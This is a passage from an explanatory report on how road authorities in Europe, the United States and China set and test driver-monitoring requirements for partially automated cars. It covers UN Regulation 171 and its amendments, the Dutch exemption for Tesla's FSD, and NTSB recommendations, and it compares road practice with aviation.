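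That review is possible only if the airline can reconstruct what the crew saw at the time, and ECA and IFALPA also ask for this ability. The associations want airlines to use such data only with pilots' collective consent and with protection against disciplinary, criminal or commercial use, and they are especially cautious about eye tracking. These conditions slow some research but protect the quality of the evidence. If an airline punishes pilots for missing an error, crews will have good reason to open the runway notices just so the record shows they did, whether or not they read them.

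## How road authorities set and test oversight requirements

Road authorities place nearly all their oversight requirements on the car, because most drivers never take another test after getting a licence, whereas airline pilots keep going back to the simulator. In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a national authority checks the car against a UN regulation before it goes on sale. The United States has no standard for partial automation, and its regulator acts mainly after crashes.

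### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect on 22 September 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and treats them as SAE Level 2.

The wording of each requirement shows how strictly it applies. A system that "shall" do something must do it in every relevant test, while one that "shall aim to" do it may sometimes fail. For example, drivers must always be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. But the car only has to aim to avoid a collision it has detected, so the driver may still have to act to avoid it.

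The car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. It tracks visual attention mainly by gaze and can use head position when the camera can't detect the eyes. The manufacturer lists the areas that matter for each driving task, so a glance at the mirror before a lane change can count as attentive, but a look at the instrument panel never does.

If the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond within these times:

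| Time since the driver looked away or let go | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Visual warning with sound or vibration | Visual warning (by 10 s if the eyes are on the road) |
| 8 s | Stronger warning | |
| 13 s | Instruction to take over at once | |
| 15 s | | Sound or vibration added |
| 18 s | Car starts to bring itself to a stop | |
| 25 s | | Car starts to bring itself to a stop |

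If the driver looks away from the road, a car moving at 30 metres per second can travel 150 metres before it gives the first warning and 540 metres before it begins to stop. A car that can suggest and make lane changes on the motorway must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane to stop, which is safer than stopping in traffic. The manufacturer must lock the driver out of the assistance system until the next start, but only after the car has begun more than one such stop.

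The regulation allows the first eye warning to come as late as it did in Ford's BlueCruise. It also lets the car treat the driver as attentive again after a look of only 0.2 seconds, the length of the last glance at the road before the San Antonio crash. Manufacturers must address repeated short glances, for instance by requiring a longer look, but the regulation sets no figure. An authority could therefore accept an accumulating timer or something much weaker.

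The regulation's introduction states that the better a system works, the less drivers are likely to supervise it, and that monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering. Manufacturers must have strategies against over-reliance, but they demonstrate these by meeting the rules on information, monitoring and warnings, so they can comply without measuring how drivers behave after a month of use.

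Drivers must be able to see whether the system is active, what manoeuvre it intends and when it is approaching a limit. Manufacturers must provide free information in plain language and must not mislead customers about what the system can do. UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand this information.

### How authorities check compliance

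Compliance checks consist of an audit, physical tests on a track and public roads, and monitoring after approval. Simulations can supplement the tests if the manufacturer shows that they are credible.

For the audit, the manufacturer lists the system's limits, such as weather or road types it can't handle, and says which ones the car can detect. For each limit the car can't detect, the manufacturer has to explain why the system is still safe.

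Suppose a carmaker seeks approval for a cruise control that ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, like the one in the Fords that crashed. The carmaker would have to document that limit and explain it to drivers. If it argues that the system is safe because the driver will brake, its case depends on the driver monitoring. The authority should then ask for evidence that drivers do brake, but the regulation does not specify how many drivers to test or how often they may fail to brake.

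After approval, the UN rule requires the manufacturer to notify the authority as soon as practical when it learns of a crash that set off an airbag or left someone needing medical help, if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. The US window is 30 seconds, so a crash in which the driver switched the system off ten seconds before impact would be reportable in the US but not under the UN rule.

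Manufacturers also report at least once a year on crashes, distance driven, system shutdowns and the number of times the car had to act because the driver did not respond. They do not have to report first warnings. In the month-long IIHS study of Tesla drivers, first warnings became more frequent while escalated warnings became rarer. If a fleet followed the same pattern, its annual report could look reassuring even as its drivers became less attentive.

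It is also unclear how long these duties last. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Germany asked the UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, in May 2026 what the legal basis is for requirements that continue after a model goes out of production. Germany also asked what happens if the manufacturer closes, since the cars may stay on the road for many more years.

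### From confirming a manoeuvre to vetoing it

The original text allowed the car to change lanes only if the driver commanded the manoeuvre or confirmed the car's proposal, which is action by consent. Two sets of amendments have moved the regulation towards action by exception.

| Version | Takes effect | Who can start a manoeuvre | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | September 2024 | Driver commands or confirms | On the wheel |
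| 01 series | September 2025 | Also the car, on motorways | Can be off on motorways, but not for manoeuvres the car starts |
| 02 series | Expected January 2027 | Also the car, on all roads | Can be off on motorways and similar roads, even for manoeuvres the car starts |

GRVA endorsed the 02 series in January 2026, and the committee that votes on UN vehicle regulations adopted it in June, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records. An amendment takes effect six months after the UN notifies the countries concerned, unless enough of them object (European Commission, 2025). DonanımHaber's *Tesla FSD için Avrupa’da kritik aşamaya geçiliyor*, a Turkish technology report written before the vote, gave January 2027 as the expected start date. That fits the January 2027 start date that The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says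 UN* (2026) reports for separate rules on fully automated cars, adopted at the same session.

A driver who can only veto a lane change depends more on the car to check the lane. The regulation has a sensible rule for this. If the rear sensors detect nothing, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. It may change lanes only if that vehicle could keep a one-second gap by braking gently:

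range needed = closing speed × 0.4 s + closing speed² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + distance the car travels in 1 s

On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h needs a rearward sensor range of about 60 metres to overtake. At 60 km/h it needs about 87 metres, so a car whose sensors reach 80 metres would have to stay behind the lorry. The rule assumes that nobody approaches faster than 130 km/h, which is often false on German motorways without a speed limit. In those cases, the driver's mirror check is still the main protection.

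### The case for the change and the objections

The official safety case for the 02 series rests on little evidence. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's representative asked in January 2026 whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before they were amended again. Norway asked a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. GRVA's chair said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and invited delegations to send data.

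Norway welcomed the new text's stricter driver monitoring. But it had reservations about allowing more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, because these could make driver assistance too similar to automated driving.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road safety organisation, opposes the change more strongly. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) warns that at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings, drivers may have almost no chance to override the car unless their foot is already on the brake. The driver is still legally responsible. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) adds that a driver who is looking at the road may be thinking about something else.

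The Swedish test-track experiments support the argument about attention, since drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. They give less support to ETSC's claim that taking the hands off the wheel slows reactions, because holding the wheel made no difference. If that result holds on public roads, requiring hands on the wheel in towns is a weak safeguard. Whether the driver expects the car to act is more important.

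Hands-off driving may also be allowed beyond motorways under the 01 series. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would permit it at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like roads". One version from the carmakers' association defines these as divided roads with speed limits of at least 80 km/h and no level junctions, but pedestrians and cyclists may use them. Norway asked what safety benefit the concept would bring, and GRVA sent an amended proposal to a November 2026 vote.

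### Tesla's approval by exemption

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 although the system does not fully comply with Regulation 171. The system is "end-to-end", meaning that one large machine-learning model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. In the RDW presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that such a model sometimes can't practically be held to specific limits, and that conventional tests don't suit it because its behaviour is hard to repeat.

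Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer proves at least an equivalent level of safety. Nobody has established how much safety Regulation 171 provides, so that comparison has no firm baseline. ETSC argues in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that Tesla's system appears to go beyond even the 02 series. For example, drivers can take their hands off the wheel in towns.

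According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW spent more than 3,000 hours on over 1,000 test runs, checked Tesla's statistical analysis, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres in Europe. It also changed Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. ETSC had asked how RDW assessed over-reliance over weeks of use, but the explanation mentions no study of drivers who had used the system for that long.

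RDW has also softened its conclusion. When it announced the approval, it wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it described the system as "at least as safe".

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", according to RDW, which does not define the term. If it means major collisions, a count of zero is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 8 million kilometres. RDW gives no matching figure for Teslas driven manually on the same roads over that period, so the record is encouraging but does not yet show a benefit.

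Other governments have obtained changes to Tesla's system. Drivers could originally set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the 10% margin in November. Germany had demanded the lower margin and a new name, according to *Tesla schimbă regulile pentru șoferii din Europa. Ce restricții apar* (2026), and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts. These changes help with speeding and the misleading name, but they don't address whether drivers notice the system's errors.

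EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to allow the system throughout the Union, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population. *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a rejection would cancel the national approvals. If the vote succeeds, Gouweleeuw and Mostert expect talks on changing the regulations to accommodate the technology, so an exemption for one carmaker could shape the rules for all carmakers.

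### The United States checks after the sale

US manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, none of which sets performance requirements for partial automation. A carmaker can therefore sell a hands-free system without showing the road safety regulator, NHTSA, how its driver monitoring works. NHTSA learns of problems from complaints and from the crash reports that manufacturers must file. It can then open a defect investigation and, if necessary, order a recall.

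In December 2023, after a two-year investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's safeguards might not prevent misuse. It updated the software to make warnings more prominent. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed. There was no standard, so neither Tesla nor NHTSA had a figure for how attentive the update should make drivers.

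NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. Two more investigations concern Tesla's FSD. One examines traffic violations such as running red lights, and the other examines whether the car fails to warn drivers when glare or other conditions impair its cameras. Around June 2026, ETSC described both as still open.

One clear advantage of the US approach is that NHTSA collects and publishes crash reports for the whole country, while the EU has no central agency that investigates these crashes. European authorities can exchange incident data through a shared database, under guidance that the UN adopted by 41 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025). But this exchange doesn't give independent researchers the data they would need to check a claim like RDW's.

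### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

The NTSB investigates crashes but can't regulate. After the two BlueCruise crashes, NTSB (2026) sent recommendations to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. It asked NHTSA to require three things in new cars with Level 2 systems:

- automatic notification of the manufacturer after a reportable crash
- recording of warnings, faults and whether the automation was available and on
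- driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and warns early enough to keep glances short

It asked the department for guidelines on designs that keep drivers engaged and on maximum speeds for automation. It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is used, and limit speeding.

The monitoring recommendation is stricter than the original Regulation 171, which lets the manufacturer decide how to treat repeated glances and has no specific test for a phone held in the line of sight. Either crash might have happened in a car that met the UN's minimum requirements.

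The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, by mid-July. NHTSA has since announced several rulemaking projects. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists tyres, lights for automated vehicles and a series of workshops, but no standard for Level 2. According to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, the agency is also spending $5 million on a partnership to develop performance standards for automated vehicles. Those standards would cover cars that don't need a supervising driver.

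Jacob reports in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that NHTSA proposed on 24 November moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, because tests of 2025 models found that they did not reliably avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. The delay may produce better braking systems, but it also leaves drivers as the main protection for longer. Even the full standard tests braking for a vehicle ahead only up to about 62 mph, and both of the Fords that crashed were going faster than that.

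Responses to the NTSB's earlier recommendations also give little reason to expect quick action. In 2017 the NTSB asked for better data on automated systems in crashes, and it has now closed those recommendations as "unacceptable action". It rated the response to its 2020 recommendations on driver monitoring acceptable, but replaced those recommendations in 2026 because the United States still did not require driver monitoring.

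### China and the wider EU rules

China is writing a mandatory standard for what it calls combined driver assistance. Its industry ministry published a draft in September 2025, six months after three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The draft would require systems to monitor drivers' hands and eyes, and was due to apply from 2027. China was still working on the standard when it asked GRVA about safety evidence. Its researchers told GRVA in May 2026 that a separate national standard for assisted parking should be approved by the end of the year.

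The EU also has distraction rules that apply whether or not the car is steering. Autonews' *Поиск пешеходов и слежка за взглядом. В ЕС обновили требования к машинам* reports that new cars have had to track the driver's gaze since July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in the lap. This is stricter than the five seconds in Regulation 171, but drivers can switch the distraction warning off, while a partial automation system can't run without its monitoring. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026), the EU also backed new UN regulations on drowsiness and distraction warnings at a March 2026 session. These regulations could extend similar rules to other countries.

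Articles 107 and 109 of the EU's AI Act amend the vehicle approval laws much as Article 108 amends aviation law, so the Act's oversight requirements apply to cars only through new rules that the European Commission writes. The detailed requirements for partial automation come from a UN regulation that countries outside the EU also negotiate. The Act may therefore influence the EU's position in those negotiations more than it directly changes any car.

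### What consumer ratings add

Safety ratings can reward safeguards that the law does not require. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving on how well the car assists, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and how well it protects people if something goes wrong. The assistance score counts only up to the level of the engagement score, so better steering can't make up for poor monitoring. In 2020, a Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance but only 36 for engagement, and was graded "moderate" overall. Driver monitoring has also counted towards Euro NCAP's main star rating since 2023, and it carries more weight from 2026.

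IIHS rates only the safeguards. It checks whether the system monitors both the driver's eyes and hands, escalates its warnings quickly, locks out drivers who ignore them, and requires seat belts and emergency braking. The driver must also start or confirm every lane change, so a system that changes lanes on its own, as the 02 series allows, would lose points. In the first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise and both Tesla systems.

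These ratings inform buyers and give carmakers a reason to improve. They score design features that researchers believe will keep drivers attentive, but nobody has yet shown that drivers of highly rated systems catch more errors. Carmakers can also design for the test, for example with a timer that detects the pattern of glances Euro NCAP uses but misses a slightly different one.

### How road practice compares with aviation

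Aviation authorities test equipment with trained pilots and then require airlines to keep training them. Road authorities must allow for any licensed driver, including one who has never read the manual, which should give them more reason to test with ordinary users. In practice, they test the car itself much more thoroughly than how people use it.

Road authorities can draw on more data than aviation authorities. Flight diversions are rare, whereas Tesla's Dutch customers drove 24 million kilometres in about two months. If manufacturers had to report first warnings per 1,000 kilometres, grouped by how long each driver had used the system, an authority could see within months whether attention was declining. RDW already receives monthly reports and could ask for these figures.

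| | Aviation | Roads under UN and EU rules | US roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | EASA or the FAA, before use | A national authority, before sale | The manufacturer certifies; NHTSA can investigate and order recalls |
| User training | Training for each aircraft type and regular simulator checks | None; free information for drivers | None |
| Monitoring of the user | A second pilot and flight recorders, but no routine gaze tracking | Hands and eyes, with fixed maximum warning times | The manufacturer decides |
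| Incident data | Crews and airlines report incidents; independent agencies investigate accidents | Manufacturers report to the approval authority; no central EU investigator | Manufacturers report to NHTSA, which publishes the data; the NTSB investigates selected crashes |
| What counts as proof | Analysis, simulator trials with pilots and flight tests | An audit, track and road tests, and reports from use | No advance proof for partial automation; defects emerge from crashes and complaints |
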